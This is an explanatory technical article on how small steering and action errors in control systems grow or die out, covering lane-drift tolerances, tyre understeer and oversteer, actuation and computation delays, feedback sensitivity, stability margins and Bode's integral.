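# Sensitivity to small action errors in control systems, from steering to severe failure

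## What does it mean for a control system to be sensitive or brittle?

A control system is a machine or program that keeps a physical process on course by repeatedly acting on it. Thermostats do this for room temperature, autopilots for aircraft, and lane-keeping software for cars. Each action changes the situation in which the system chooses the next one, so the effects of a small error can last and grow. A steering angle that is wrong by a fraction of a degree may make no difference a second later, or it may put the car in a ditch.

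Sensitivity is how much the outcome changes per unit change in an action or in the system's condition. A system is brittle if it performs well in normal conditions but its performance collapses under a small disturbance. A system can have either property without the other.

### A car that keeps its lane

Lee (2026), in *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles*, describes a simulated car with four numbers: its distance from the centre of the lane, the angle of its heading, and the rate at which each of these is changing. Together they form the *state*, which is whatever one has to know about a system now in order to predict what it will do next. The *action* is a single number, the angle of the front wheels. (Control engineers call it an input.) The *dynamics* is the rule by which the present state and action produce the next state, in this case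 0.01 seconds later. Lee writes it as

x(i+1) = A·x(i) + B·u(i) + w

where x is the state, u is the steering angle, and w is the disturbance that comes from the curve of the road. A and B are tables of constants that follow from the car's mass, speed and tyres. In B, the steering angle acts only on the two rates of change. The position of the car responds one step later, so a steering error does not show in the car's position at the moment it occurs.

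The *policy* is the rule the controller uses to choose an action from what it observes. Lee's controller observes the lane through one camera and estimates the two rates that the camera cannot measure. It then plans steering angles for the next 30 steps, carries out the first, and plans again. Other cars use a neural network that converts the camera image directly into a steering angle. In both designs, an *actuator*, such as a steering motor, turns the wheels.

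The car runs in *closed loop* because each new steering angle depends on a state that earlier steering helped to produce. It would run in *open loop* if it carried out a prepared list of angles regardless of the results. Closing the loop helps the car stay on course. On curved roads at 20 metres per second, Lee's simulated car stayed within about two and a half centimetres of the centre. But closing the loop also makes cause and effect circular, and Åström and Murray (2008) warn in *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook, that such systems often behave counterintuitively.

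*VLADriveBench* (2026) tests driving models that write out their reasoning before they act. One experiment replaced the reasoning of a model called ORION with text that called for acceleration. Judged one step at a time, the model then planned longer paths, which means faster driving. But when the simulated car followed those plans, it went slightly slower than before, at 6.35 metres per second against 6.45. The difference is small and rests on three repeats, but it is in the opposite direction from the single-step result.

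The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the time, over which someone judges the system's behaviour. At Lee's step length, one minute of driving is 6,000 steps.

### Where action errors come from

An action error is the difference between the action carried out and the one intended or needed. These errors often come from the policy itself. A program that copies a driver can only come close to the driver's steering angle, because angles vary continuously, whereas a program that copies a chess player can pick exactly the same move. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) starts from the fact that imperfect learning leads to small errors, which may push the learner off course over the length of the task.

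Hardware adds its own errors. The wheels may point slightly left when the computer commands a steering angle of zero. Lee lists such steering-angle offsets, along with wrongly estimated tyre stiffness and a sideways slope of the road, as causes of a steady tracking error that does not average out. Actuators also have friction and limits on how far and how fast they can move (Åström, 2020, *Feedback Fundamentals*). A steering motor already at its limit cannot carry out a larger command, even if the command is correct. Random noise in the actuator also causes errors, as does sensor noise, because feedback turns a wrong measurement into a wrong action.

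Delay can also make a control system sensitive, and part of that delay is mechanical. In simulated double lane changes, *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Navigation with a Clothoid-Based Lateral Controller* (2026) found a lag between turning the steering wheel and the path curving. The lag grew with speed but barely changed with the weight of the load. *Drifting in the Future* (2026) studies a test car whose engine and steering both respond late. In an idealised simulation, the car began to oscillate as the researchers added longer artificial delays.

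Computation also takes time, especially in large neural networks. Many of them produce a batch of actions at once, which the machine then carries out one by one. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives an example in which the network needs 100 milliseconds and each action lasts 20. The first action is based on an observation 100 milliseconds old, the second on one 120 milliseconds old, the third on one 140 milliseconds old, and so on. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 2.8 metres in 140 milliseconds.

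*vla.simd* (2026), a study of robot control on ordinary processors, compares two ways for a robot to handle a batch of actions that arrives late. The robot can carry out the whole batch from the first action, which makes every action late, or it can discard the actions whose time has passed and carry out the rest on schedule. Either way, each action is based on an observation at least as old as the time the computation took. The scene changes during that time, and an action that was right for the earlier scene becomes an error. The robot benchmark *Roboclock* (2026) reproduces these changes by letting its simulated world run while the model computes.

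Pausing to compute can greatly reduce a robot's success rate when its target is moving. *VLALagBench* (2026) tested this with vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. A target moving at 0.1 metres per second travels two centimetres during a 200-millisecond computation delay. On one task, π0.5 succeeded in 48.5% of attempts when the robot paused for each computation and in 81.5% when it kept moving in the meantime. For another model, MolmoAct2, the figures were 57% and 92%. The two conditions differed only in the timing of execution.

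### Three fates of one small error

The simplest model that shows what becomes of an action error has one line:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + e

Here x is the deviation from the intended path, which starts at zero, and e is a small error added at every step. The factor a determines how much of the current deviation carries over into the next step. It describes the closed loop of car and policy together, so the same car can have a different a under a different policy. Adding up the steps gives x(n) = e·(1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a), or n·e when a is 1. With e = 0.01, the deviation develops as follows.

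| a | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.093 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 11.6 |

For a = 0.9, each error shrinks by a tenth at every step. The deviation levels off near 0.1, where the tenth lost at each step equals the 0.01 added. For a = 1, the errors don't shrink, so they add up. For a = 1.1, each error grows by a tenth at every step, and the deviation grows exponentially. If there is only a single error of 0.01, at the first step, then by step 50 it has shrunk to 0.00006 for a = 0.9, stayed at 0.01 for a = 1, or grown to 1.07 for a = 1.1.

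In the table, the three systems are still hard to tell apart after ten steps, so all of them could pass a short test. A more accurate controller gives only limited help when a is above 1. Halving e halves the final deviation in every row, but for a = 1.1 the deviation eventually doubles about every seven steps, so a controller with half the error reaches the same deviation only about seven steps later.

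Real systems have several numbers in their state, and their errors vary from step to step. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use a definition of stability that covers this general case. Take two copies of a system, start them in slightly different states and give them slightly different actions. The system is stable if the distance between the copies at step t is never more than

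C·ρᵗ⁻¹·(difference at the start) + C·(sum over earlier steps k of ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ·(difference in action at step k))

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and C is at least 1. Every past action error counts, but each further step multiplies its weight by ρ. The constant C leaves room for a deviation that swells for a while before it shrinks. If no action error exceeds e and both copies start in the same state, the distance can never exceed C·e/(1 − ρ), and with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9 that is the ceiling of 0.1 from the table. Åström and Murray put the same idea in five words: "bounded disturbances give bounded errors". By that standard a = 1 already fails, since a constant error, however small, eventually carries the system any distance at all.

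### When a smooth deviation meets a barrier

In the one-line model, a 4% larger error gives a 4% larger deviation, but the damage can jump from nothing to a collision. Suppose a is 1, x is measured in metres, and a barrier stands half a metre from the car's intended path. With e = 0.0098, the car is 0.49 metres off the path after 50 steps and misses the barrier. With e = 0.0102, it would end up 0.51 metres off, so it hits the barrier. A kerb or an oncoming car creates the same kind of threshold, though the oncoming car is there only briefly. The point at which damage jumps depends as much on the surroundings as on the controller.

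A control system can fail with little warning, as tests on a real car show. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) describes a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 kilometres per hour along a street with parked cars and no lane markings. A neural network chose the steering angle from camera images, which the researchers distorted as the car drove. One distortion, a high-pass filter that keeps edges and suppresses smooth areas, had little effect on the network in tests on recorded drives, where the mean squared steering error was 0.10, against 2.66 for the most disruptive distortion. On the street, the car completed 96% of the route with the filter on and then collided. Excluding the last five metres, it had strayed no further from its normal path than in a run that it finished. Other failures gave more warning. When patches of the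 image were blanked out, the car strayed about a fifth further in the runs that failed than in the run that succeeded.

### Sensitive but reliable, insensitive but brittle

Two invented cars both follow the one-line model. The first has a = 0.98. It is sensitive, drifting to 0.64 in 50 steps with an error of 0.02 per step, and to 0.95 with an error of 0.03. But it is predictable, because increasing the error by half increases the deviation by half, whatever the size of the error. An engineer can therefore use the largest likely error to work out how wide the lane has to be.

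The second car has a = 0.5 while the deviation stays below 0.05, but beyond that a jumps to 1.1, perhaps because the tyres lose their grip or because the camera images are now unlike any the network was trained on. With an error of 0.02, this car settles at 0.04 and looks about sixteen times better than the first. With an error of 0.03, it crosses the limit at the third step, and by step 50 it is more than 30 metres away in the model. Any test with errors only up to 0.02 would rank the second car as safer.

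The Passat behaved somewhat like the second car. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied the high-pass filter at several strengths. The steering error on recorded drives was nearly the same at all of them, but the Passat completed the route at the second-highest strength and collided at the highest. The team reports one outcome per strength, so chance may have played a part.

A vehicle can be too insensitive. A clumsy command does little harm in a car that hardly responds to its steering, but that car also cannot swerve around a child who steps into the road. The Wright brothers faced a similar trade-off. Åström and Murray recount that other early aviators tried to build stable aeroplanes, which would have been easier to fly but were too hard to manoeuvre to get into the air. The Wright Flyer was unstable but manoeuvrable, and it made the first successful flight in 1903. Its pilot had to correct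 it continuously, and it would have crashed if the pilot had let go of the stick. Within about a decade, Elmer Sperry's autopilot could make such corrections automatically, and a Curtiss aircraft fitted with one held level flight while a mechanic walked along the wing.

Sensitivity of this kind is useful only if something can correct the vehicle quickly and accurately enough. Stability margins measure how much delay a control loop can take before its corrections start to do harm. Some designs leave no margin at all. Åström describes a motorcycle steered by its rear wheel, which the US Department of Transportation commissioned as a safe design but nobody could ride.

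## How does a fraction of a degree of steering take a car out of its lane?

A small steering error slowly turns a car away from the direction of its lane, and the car then drives out of the lane along its new heading. Geometry alone gives a good first estimate of how long this takes, but it leaves out the tyres. Tyres make most cars less sensitive to steering at motorway speed than this estimate suggests, and can make a few far more sensitive.

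### The bicycle model

The simplest useful model of a turning car is the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) gives its kinematic form, which assumes that the wheels never slip sideways. If the front wheel makes an angle δ with the car, and the axles are a distance L apart (the wheelbase), the car follows a circle of radius L/tan δ, or approximately L/δ for small angles in radians. At speed v, the car turns at a rate of v divided by the radius, or about (v/L)·δ, which is called the yaw rate.

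Now let the car drive along a straight lane, where the right steering angle is zero, with a constant steering error Δδ. The drift follows in three steps:

heading error after t seconds = (v/L)·Δδ·t

sideways speed = v · heading error = (v²/L)·Δδ·t

sideways offset after T seconds: y = v²T²Δδ/(2L)

The 2 appears because the sideways speed rises steadily from zero, so its average is half its final value.

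The offset grows with the square of speed because a faster car changes heading faster and also moves sideways faster for every degree of heading error. It grows with the square of duration because the heading error increases with time, and the sideways speed it causes adds up over that time. Since v·T is the distance travelled, the formula is equivalent to y = (distance)²·Δδ/(2L). In this model the car follows the same arc at any speed, but a faster car gets further along it before anyone reacts.

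If the wheels return to straight ahead after a steering error, the car keeps its wrong heading and continues to drift sideways. When the error lasts only 0.2 seconds, the car still drifts about a fifth as far in 1.85 seconds as it would have with the error present throughout, although the error lasted only a ninth of that time. To get back, the car has to steer the other way. Errors that alternate between left and right partly correct the heading themselves, so a constant error is more dangerous.

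### A tolerance of 0.84 degrees

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, work out how large a steering error a simulated car can absorb, as a yardstick for a mathematical check of steering networks. Their lane is 3.5 metres wide and their car, a Tesla Model 3 with its mirrors, 2.164 metres. A centred car therefore has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres on either side. This is its lane budget, the distance it can move sideways before part of it leaves the lane. The wheelbase is 3.005 metres, the speed 8.94 metres per second (20 miles per hour), and the error lasts 1.85 seconds. Solving the offset formula for the error gives

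Δδ = 2 · 3.005 · 0.668 / (8.94² · 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees

at the front wheels. With an error of exactly this size, the car is 5 centimetres off centre after half a second and 20 centimetres off after one second. It covers the remaining 47 centimetres in the last 0.85 seconds, and by then its heading is wrong by 4.6 degrees.

At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the same calculation gives a tolerance of 0.075 degrees, about an eleventh as much. An error of 0.84 degrees would use up the available room in the lane in 0.55 seconds.

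The 1.85 seconds is a fitted constant for how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose it on a simulated highway, from the steering bias at which the car began to leave its lane, and reused it on a second road. Their verdicts on the highway stay the same over a 1.7-fold range of this constant, which includes the roughly 1.5 seconds that human drivers need to react to a surprise. But the tolerance is sensitive to the constant, because it varies with the inverse square of the duration. With 1.5 seconds instead of 1.85, the tolerance rises from 0.84 to 1.28 degrees at the lower speed and from 0.075 to 0.11 degrees at 30 metres per second. The team fitted the constant only at 8.94 metres per second, so any figure for motorway speed is an extrapolation.

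The formula also slightly underestimates how far the front of the car drifts, because it gives the position of the middle of the rear axle. The front axle is three metres further along a heading that is 4.6 degrees off, which puts it another 24 centimetres towards the edge of the lane. At 30 metres per second, the final heading error is only 1.4 degrees and the difference shrinks to 7 centimetres.

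Both tolerances correspond to the same sideways acceleration. A car that moves 0.668 metres sideways in 1.85 seconds, starting with no sideways speed, accelerates sideways at 0.39 metres per second squared, about 4% of gravity. The lane and the duration determine this acceleration. Forward speed affects only the steering angle needed to produce it, which also depends on the tyres.

### Tyre slip and understeer

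A tyre produces sideways force only when it points slightly away from the direction it travels. When the angle between the two, called the slip angle, is small, the force is proportional to it, and the force per unit of slip angle is the tyre's cornering stiffness. In a turn both axles need sideways force, so both slip. If the front axle slips more than the rear, the car turns less than the bicycle geometry predicts, which is called understeer. If the rear slips more, the car turns more sharply than predicted, which is called oversteer. If both slip equally, the car turns as predicted and is called neutral.

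A single number, the understeer gradient K, captures the difference. To hold a turn of radius R, the front wheels need the angle

δ = L/R + K·a

where a = v²/R is the sideways acceleration. For a car of mass m,

K = (m/L)·(l_r/C_f − l_f/C_r)

where l_f and l_r are the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles, and C_f and C_r are the cornering stiffnesses of the axles. The yaw rate per unit of steering angle, which was v/L without slip, becomes v/(L + Kv²). A positive K means understeer and a negative K oversteer.

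K is easy to measure. A driver follows a large painted circle, slowly speeds up, and records the steering angle needed to stay on it. If the angle has to increase, the car understeers. SAE's *Steady-State Directional Control Test Procedures for Passenger Cars and Light Trucks* (2025) standardises tests of this kind. One can also calculate K from the car's properties. *Sensitivity-Orthogonal Residual Learning for Adaptive Sideslip and Cornering Stiffness Estimation* (Ji, Won and Han, 2026) lists the mass, dimensions and axle stiffnesses of a Hyundai Ioniq 5, which give a K of 0.0026 rad·s²/m, or 1.5 degrees of extra steering for each g of sideways acceleration. In *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026) obtained values for a 2011 Nissan Leaf that give a K of 0.0063, or 3.5 degrees per g.

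For the lane drift, a is 0.39 metres per second squared at every speed, so understeer adds a fixed amount to the tolerance. The Ioniq's K adds 0.06 degrees and the Leaf's adds 0.14 degrees. The table uses these values with the lane, wheelbase and duration of the published case.

| Speed | No tyre slip | With the Ioniq's K | With the Leaf's K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.94 m/s | 0.84° | 0.90° | 0.98° |
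| 20 m/s | 0.17° | 0.23° | 0.31° |
| 30 m/s | 0.075° | 0.13° | 0.22° |

The correction hardly matters at town speed, but at 30 metres per second it makes the tolerance nearly two to three times as large. It also keeps the tolerance from falling towards zero at very high speed, because the added 0.06 or 0.14 degrees remains. These figures assume that the car is already in a steady turn. It actually takes a few tenths of a second to settle into one, which makes the drift a little smaller still.

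Polack and colleagues consider the no-slip model valid as long as the sideways acceleration stays below 0.5·μ·g, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road. The lane drift's 0.39 metres per second squared is well within this limit, which is more than 4 on dry asphalt. But they derived the limit for planning a path through bends, where a tenth of a degree of steering makes little difference. On a straight motorway, that is more than the entire no-slip tolerance, so meeting the limit doesn't show that the model is accurate enough here.

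The no-slip model is clearly inaccurate in tight bends. Aertssen and colleagues drove the Leaf around a circle with a radius of about 23 metres. Every tenth of a second, they started several models from the car's measured state and used each to predict the next five seconds. The no-slip model placed the car too far towards the inside of the circle, by an average of 1.2 metres at a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared and 2.9 metres at 6. A model with proportional tyre forces placed it too far towards the outside, by 0.3 and 0.5 metres. A third model, with a full tyre curve, did worse than the proportional one in the faster test (0.7 metres), partly because its extra parameters were hard to estimate.

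### Oversteer and the critical speed

If K is negative, L + Kv² shrinks as the car speeds up, and the yaw rate per degree of steering grows faster than the geometry predicts. At the critical speed, √(L/|K|), the denominator reaches zero. Above that speed the car is unstable, and a small deviation in heading grows even when the steering angle is exactly right, unless a driver or controller keeps correcting it. *Dual-Envelope Constrained Nonlinear MPC for Distributed Drive Electric Vehicles Drifting* (Gan, Song and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit from the equations of motion.

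Swapping the Ioniq's front and rear axle data changes the sign of K, to −0.0026, and gives a critical speed of 34 metres per second (122 kilometres per hour). At 40 metres per second, under the equations of motion, a deviation doubles about every 0.6 seconds. It would grow to more than five times its original size before a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react could respond.

Manufacturers design almost all cars on the market to understeer, as a suspension engineer explains in The Autopian's *Tesla Model S And Ford GT Engineer Explains How To Design Oversteer*. A driver who loses control of such a car in a bend tends to leave the road nose first, and the nose absorbs an impact better than the side or the rear. Understeering cars can still be unstable. *Semilinear single-track vehicle models with distributed tyre friction dynamics* (2026), which also models the flexing of the tyres, finds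 steady, non-oscillating divergence only in oversteering cars above a critical speed, but it also finds unstable combinations of speed and stiffness in neutral and strongly understeering cars. Mildly understeering cars may be stable at every speed.

K can also change during a car's life, because cornering stiffness depends on tyre wear, pressure, load and temperature. If all four tyres lose a fifth of their stiffness, K rises by a quarter and the Ioniq understeers more. A loss at the rear alone lowers K, and by the formula for K, the Ioniq would begin to oversteer once its rear axle had lost about 38% of its stiffness.

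A car can estimate these changes from its own motion, but only while it turns, because tyre stiffness can't be estimated when the tyres produce no sideways force. In a simulated drive at 80 kilometres per hour with repeated steering, Ji and colleagues cut the stiffness of all four tyres by a fifth at once. A standard estimator took about seven seconds to register 90% of the change, during which the car travelled about 150 metres.

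### When the tyres run out of grip

As slip angle grows, tyre force stops increasing in proportion to it. The force rises more slowly, reaches a maximum, and in many tyres then falls slightly. Engineers call a tyre at or beyond this maximum saturated. In the tyre data for the Leaf, a front tyre carrying 4,250 newtons reaches a maximum sideways force of about 4,300 newtons. Aertssen and colleagues found that assuming proportional forces gave nearly the same result as using the full force curve, up to about three degrees of slip at the front and two at the rear.

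If the front tyres saturate first, more steering increases their slip angle but not their force, so the car turns no more sharply and runs wide. Further steering in the same direction has almost no effect, whether it is an error or a correction. The remedy is to slow down or steer less. The car remains controllable in that it does not spin, but it may still leave the road.

If the rear tyres saturate first, the front of the car keeps turning while the rear slides outwards, and the car can spin. Gan and colleagues show that a steady turn is unstable at any speed once the rear tyres are past their maximum force and the front tyres are not. Stability depends on the slope of the tyre curve at each axle's current slip, not on the stiffness near zero slip. A car that understeers in ordinary driving can therefore become unstable at the limit of grip.

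A slightly larger steering angle can leave a car less able to recover from a disturbance. Under the same conditions, a car can have both a stable steady turn and an unstable one. If a disturbance pushes it past the boundary that runs through the unstable turn, it does not return to the stable one by itself. Gan and colleagues calculated that at 60 kilometres per hour, increasing the front-wheel angle moved the two turns closer together, which leaves less room for a disturbance. At a critical angle, the nearer unstable turn disappeared. High speed makes this worse. In *Optimization-Based Autonomous Racing of 1:43 Scale RC Cars* (2017), the range of steering angles that left the model cars' tyres unsaturated narrowed as the cars went faster.

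A skilled driver or a fast controller can still hold a car with saturated rear tyres. In a drift, the driver points the front wheels towards the outside of the bend and keeps correcting. In *Sideslip-Conditioned Drift Trajectory Planning with Flow Matching and Control Barrier Functions*, Lee and Kong (2026) had a controller do this in a racing simulator. It drove about 75 kilometres at each of six requested sideslip angles (the angle between where the car points and where it travels). The car never left the track at 20 degrees, but at 45 degrees it left the track 21 times and spun five times.

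Braking reduces the grip available for steering, since a tyre has one limit for its total force. If braking uses 80% of that limit, about 60% remains for cornering, because the two forces act at right angles and combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. Braking also shifts weight from the rear wheels to the front. On the Leaf, gentle braking at 1.5 metres per second squared shifts about 400 newtons of load. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would shift about 2,100 newtons, nearly a third of what the rear axle carries at rest. Because of this shift, braking hard in a fast bend can make an understeering car oversteer.

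A tyre gains less grip from each added pound of load as the load rises, and suspension designers use this to make the front tyres saturate first. The Autopian gives figures for a tyre that gains 170 pounds of grip when its load increases from 200 to 400 pounds, but only 70 when the load increases from 800 to 1,000. An axle therefore loses grip when a bend shifts weight from its inner tyre to its outer one. A stiff front anti-roll bar makes more of this shift happen at the front axle. In a worked example with a 2,400-pound car at 0.5 g, 70% of the shift occurs at the front, which leaves the front axle with 900 pounds of cornering force and the rear with 985.

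### Ice, cargo and trailers

A small steering error starts a drift in much the same way on ice as on a dry road, but on ice the tyres have less force available to stop it. The car in the published case is moving sideways at 0.72 metres per second when it reaches the edge of its lane. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, full grip can stop that movement within 3 centimetres. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, stopping it takes at least 27 centimetres. A controller on ice must therefore begin its correction well before the car reaches the line, and make it gently, because a sharp correction can saturate the tyres. Lee and Kong name icy roads, standing water and collisions as causes of sudden oversteer.

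Heavy cargo in the back of a car moves the centre of gravity rearward, which increases l_f, reduces l_r and so lowers K. The extra load also stiffens the rear tyres, but usually by a smaller proportion than the load increases, so the car still tends to understeer less than when empty.

A trailer adds a second body that can swing, which creates another critical speed. McFadyen, Covarrubias De La Torre and McGovern (2026), in *Model-Based Trailer-Sway Suppression for Autonomous Passenger Vehicles*, calculated the motion of a small-scale car and trailer. With the cargo ahead of the trailer's axle, the car and trailer became unstable at high speed and folded steadily in one direction. With the cargo over the axle, the trailer instead swung from side to side, further each time. Moving the cargo further back lowered the speed at which this swinging began, and the first shifts rearward lowered it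 most. When they added a half-second steering pulse of 2.9 degrees to the calculation, the resulting swings died out below the critical speed but grew just above it. The calculation was for a model vehicle with partly estimated parameters, so it supports the trend but gives no speed limit for real trailers.

### From the front wheels to the steering wheel

All the tolerances so far are angles of the front wheels. The steering wheel turns further, by a factor of 17.3 in the Leaf. At that ratio, the 0.84 degrees of the published case corresponds to 14.5 degrees at the steering wheel. At 30 metres per second, the no-slip tolerance of 0.075 degrees becomes 1.3 degrees at the steering wheel, and the tolerance with the Leaf's understeer is 3.7 degrees. Anyone who compares steering errors from two studies has to check which angle each one reports.

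Real cars can have errors of this size before any controller makes a mistake. To match the Leaf's measured yaw rate on straight roads, Aertssen and colleagues had to correct the recorded steering-wheel angle by a constant 2.7 degrees, or 0.16 degrees at the front wheels. At 30 metres per second, a car with the Leaf's understeer would use up the 0.668-metre lane budget in about 2.2 seconds if its controller ignored such an offset and nothing else corrected the drift.

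In some vehicles the command is a steering torque, and the angle it produces depends on the road. *Robust Path Following Control for Vehicles with Uncertain Steering Torque* (Iwai, Hikasa and Okajima, 2026) models a resistance that grows with both speed and steering angle and is higher on mud or farmland than on asphalt. Under a constant command, the front wheels settle at the angle where the resistance balances it. If the ground doubles the resistance coefficient, the same command produces half the angle.

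## When does feedback correct an error, and when does it amplify it?

Feedback reduces an error if the correction arrives before the error changes direction. If the correction arrives after the error has reversed, it makes the new error larger. Most feedback loops therefore reduce slow errors and amplify some faster ones.

Suppose a gust would turn a car's heading by an amount d if nothing corrected it. The controller measures the actual deviation y and steers against it, which changes the heading by −L·y. Here L is the loop gain, the size of the correction per unit of deviation (it no longer stands for the wheelbase). The deviation that remains is y = d − L·y, which gives

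y = S·d, with S = 1/(1 + L)

S is the sensitivity function. With L = 9, a tenth of the deviation remains. The loop also makes the car less sensitive to changes in how it responds to commands. If soft ground halves the steering angle that each command produces, L drops from 9 to 4.5, but the car's response to a requested change of heading, L/(1 + L), drops only from 0.90 to 0.82. Åström shows that, for small changes, the relative change in the response is S times the relative change in the vehicle.

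A higher gain would always help if corrections were instantaneous, but in practice they lag, and the effect of a lag depends on how fast the disturbance swings back and forth. Engineers measure the lag as an angle, where 360 degrees is one full swing. At a lag of 180 degrees, the correction for a swing to the left arrives when the car is already swinging to the right, and pushes it further right. L is then negative. With L = −0.5 the deviation doubles, and with L = −0.9 it grows tenfold. At L = −1 the formula divides by zero, which means the swing continues without any disturbance and the loop is on the edge of instability.

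At other lags, L is a complex number, which can be pictured as an arrow whose length |L| is the size of the correction and whose direction is the lag. The size of S is 1 divided by the distance from the arrow's tip to the point −1. When |L| = 1, feedback reduces the deviation to 0.71 of its original size at a lag of 90 degrees, leaves it unchanged at 120, and multiplies it by 1.31 at 135 and by 5.7 at 170.

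### A car that corrects its heading

Suppose a car with a 3-metre wheelbase drives at 20 metres per second and steers back 0.3 degrees for every degree of heading error. Its camera, computer and steering motor together cause a 0.39-second delay. In the bicycle model without tyre slip, |L| is 2/ω, where ω is the disturbance's frequency in radians per second (rad/s). The lag is 90 degrees because heading builds up gradually from steering, plus 22.5 degrees for each rad/s of ω because of the delay. The table shows what share of a heading disturbance remains with this controller and with one that steers half as much.

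| Frequency | Time per swing | Steering 0.3° per degree | Steering 0.15° per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 rad/s | 31 s | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 rad/s | 6.3 s | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 2 rad/s | 3.1 s | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| 3.3 rad/s | 1.9 s | 2.23 | 1.40 |
| 6 rad/s | 1.0 s | 1.25 | 1.12 |

The stronger controller handles slow disturbances twice as well, but it more than doubles a swing that takes about two seconds. Without a controller, every entry would be 1.

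### Gain, phase and delay margins

A stability margin is how much a loop can change before it becomes unstable. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines two classical margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can rise or fall before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra phase lag that would make the loop unstable, measured at the frequency where |L| = 1.

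For the stronger controller, |L| = 1 at 2 rad/s, where the lag is 135 degrees and the phase margin is therefore 45 degrees. An extra delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ω·τ radians, so the delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by the frequency where |L| = 1. Since 45 degrees is 0.785 radians, the car can tolerate 0.785/2, or about 0.39 seconds, of extra delay. The lag reaches 180 degrees at 4 rad/s, where |L| = 0.5, so the gain can double before the loop becomes unstable. In this model the gain is proportional to speed, so the controller that works at 20 metres per second reaches the edge of instability at 40.

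Engineers typically require a gain margin of 2 (6 decibels) and a phase margin of 45 degrees, which this car just meets. But each margin is calculated with everything else held fixed. At 30 metres per second the gain is 50% higher, the phase margin falls to 22.5 degrees, and |L| equals 1 at a higher frequency, 3 rad/s. Both changes shorten the delay margin, which drops to 0.13 seconds, a third of what it was. *Delay and delay margin*, a course text by Laurent Lessard, describes this effect and gives an example in which multiplying the gain by ten cuts the delay margin from 3.49 to 0.30 seconds.

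Seiler and colleagues construct a more extreme example, a loop that has a phase margin of 45 degrees and stays stable if its gain doubles or falls to a fifth, yet small simultaneous changes in gain and phase make it unstable. They warn that automated design can produce such loops, because an optimiser may improve the gain and phase margins while making the loop more vulnerable to combined changes. Controllers that engineers designed by hand using graphs were usually too simple to have this problem.

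The peak sensitivity, the largest value of |S| over all frequencies, measures how close L comes to −1 from any direction, so it catches close approaches that the gain and phase margins can miss. A peak of 2 guarantees a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of about 30 degrees, but good margins do not guarantee a low peak. The car in the table has respectable margins and a peak of 2.23.

### Why errors move to other frequencies

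Lowering |S| at some frequencies generally raises it at others. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers, published the law behind this in 1945. In its modern form it reads

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π·(sum of p)

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. Each p is the growth rate of an unstable mode, a pattern of motion that grows like e^(pt) when nothing corrects it (if the mode also oscillates, p is the rate at which the oscillation grows). For a system with no unstable modes the right side is zero. The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces errors and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas cancel exactly. If feedback halves the errors in one band of frequencies, it has to double them in another band of the same width, or amplify them less over a wider one.

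The law applies to linear systems with one action and one measurement, provided the closed loop is stable and L falls faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. Without any delay, the car in the table would not meet the last condition, and feedback would reduce its heading errors at every frequency. But every real car has some delay, and even a short one makes the law apply.

A designer can move amplification to other frequencies but cannot get rid of it. Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture printed in 2003, compares this to digging a ditch, where the dirt can only be moved elsewhere. All of the amplification has to fit below a certain frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, because vibrations, computing intervals and power limits make the hardware's behaviour uncertain above it. In principle, spreading the amplification over an infinite range of frequencies could make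 it too small to notice, but the loop would have to follow its design precisely up to very high frequencies, and real hardware does not.

More aggressive control can therefore make a machine less steady even while it remains stable. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy calculated the effect of raising the bandwidth of the control loop for a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite. Going from 50% to 150% of the nominal bandwidth improved the loop's response to slow disturbances, but the peak sensitivity rose from 1.34 to 3.29 and the phase margin fell from 61 to 26 degrees. Amplification was worst just above the bandwidth. If many of the disturbances fall there, the satellite points most accurately with a slower controller, even though the usual margins would allow a faster one. *Feedback control of vortex shedding using data-driven modelling* (2026) reports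 the same effect in a fluid flow. Controllers built from more detailed models also suppressed the faster oscillations, and so amplified disturbances over a broad range of other frequencies.

### What instability adds

An unstable mode makes the right side of Bode's equation positive, so amplification outweighs reduction with any controller. Delay also limits how low the peak sensitivity can be. According to Åström, the peak is at least e^(pτ) for a loop with a delay of τ seconds around an unstable mode with growth rate p. For the oversteering car whose deviation doubled every 0.6 seconds, p is about 1.15 per second. A driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would have a peak of at least 5.6, which is too close to instability to be useful. A controller with a delay of 0.1 seconds could in theory have a peak as low as 1.12.

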